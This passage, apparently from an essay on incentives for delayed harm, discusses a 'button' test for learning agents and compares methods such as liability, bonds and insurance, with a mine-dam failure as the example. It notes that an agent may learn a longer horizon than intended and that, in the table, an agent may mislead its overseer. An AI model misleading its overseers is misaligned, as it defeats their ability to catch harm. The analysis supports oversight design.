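- The agent may expect earlier versions of itself to reason as it does. If it refuses, they probably refused too, and it avoids the −10 they would have caused. Refusing then looks better by 9, even to an agent that cares only about the present episode. An agent that considers only what its own choice causes would still press.
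- The agent may not know when it is acting. Suppose pressing costs 10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past that step will refuse for its own sake.
- The agent may have a different aim. One that simply wants not to press the button will refuse, however short its horizon.

An agent trained on immediate rewards may still consider the future. The button is a useful test partly because it can reveal that an agent has learned to look further ahead than its designers intended.

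### Who has to foresee the harm

Each method relies on somebody to recognise the later loss in time, but not always the same person.

| Method | Who has to foresee the harm | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Charge at the moment of choice | The regulator | The regulator's estimate is too low |
| Liability in year 40 | The agent | The agent has gone, does not care about that date or cannot pay |
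| Deferred pay or clawback | The agent | The agent's pay is small compared with the expected loss |
| Bond | The regulator for its size, the agent for the chance of losing it | The bond is smaller than the harm |
| Insurance for the whole period | The insurer | The premium ignores safety, or the insurer does not last |
| Longer horizon | The agent | The agent can survive the harm without paying for it |
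| Short horizon with approval | The overseer | The overseer misses the harm, or the agent misleads it |

A mine's engineers usually know more about its dam than a regulator does, which favours liability if the owner will still be there and able to pay. A charge can work badly if it depends on what the owner reports, because an owner who reports a risk of 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent pays 1 instead of 20. If the owner is likely to have sold the mine, the regulator needs its own estimate or an insurer's.

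Vale had no warning in time to act at Córrego do Feijão, and more liability would not have made the instruments detect anything. A bond or insurance policy could have guaranteed money for the survivors and the families, whether or not anyone had foreseen the failure.
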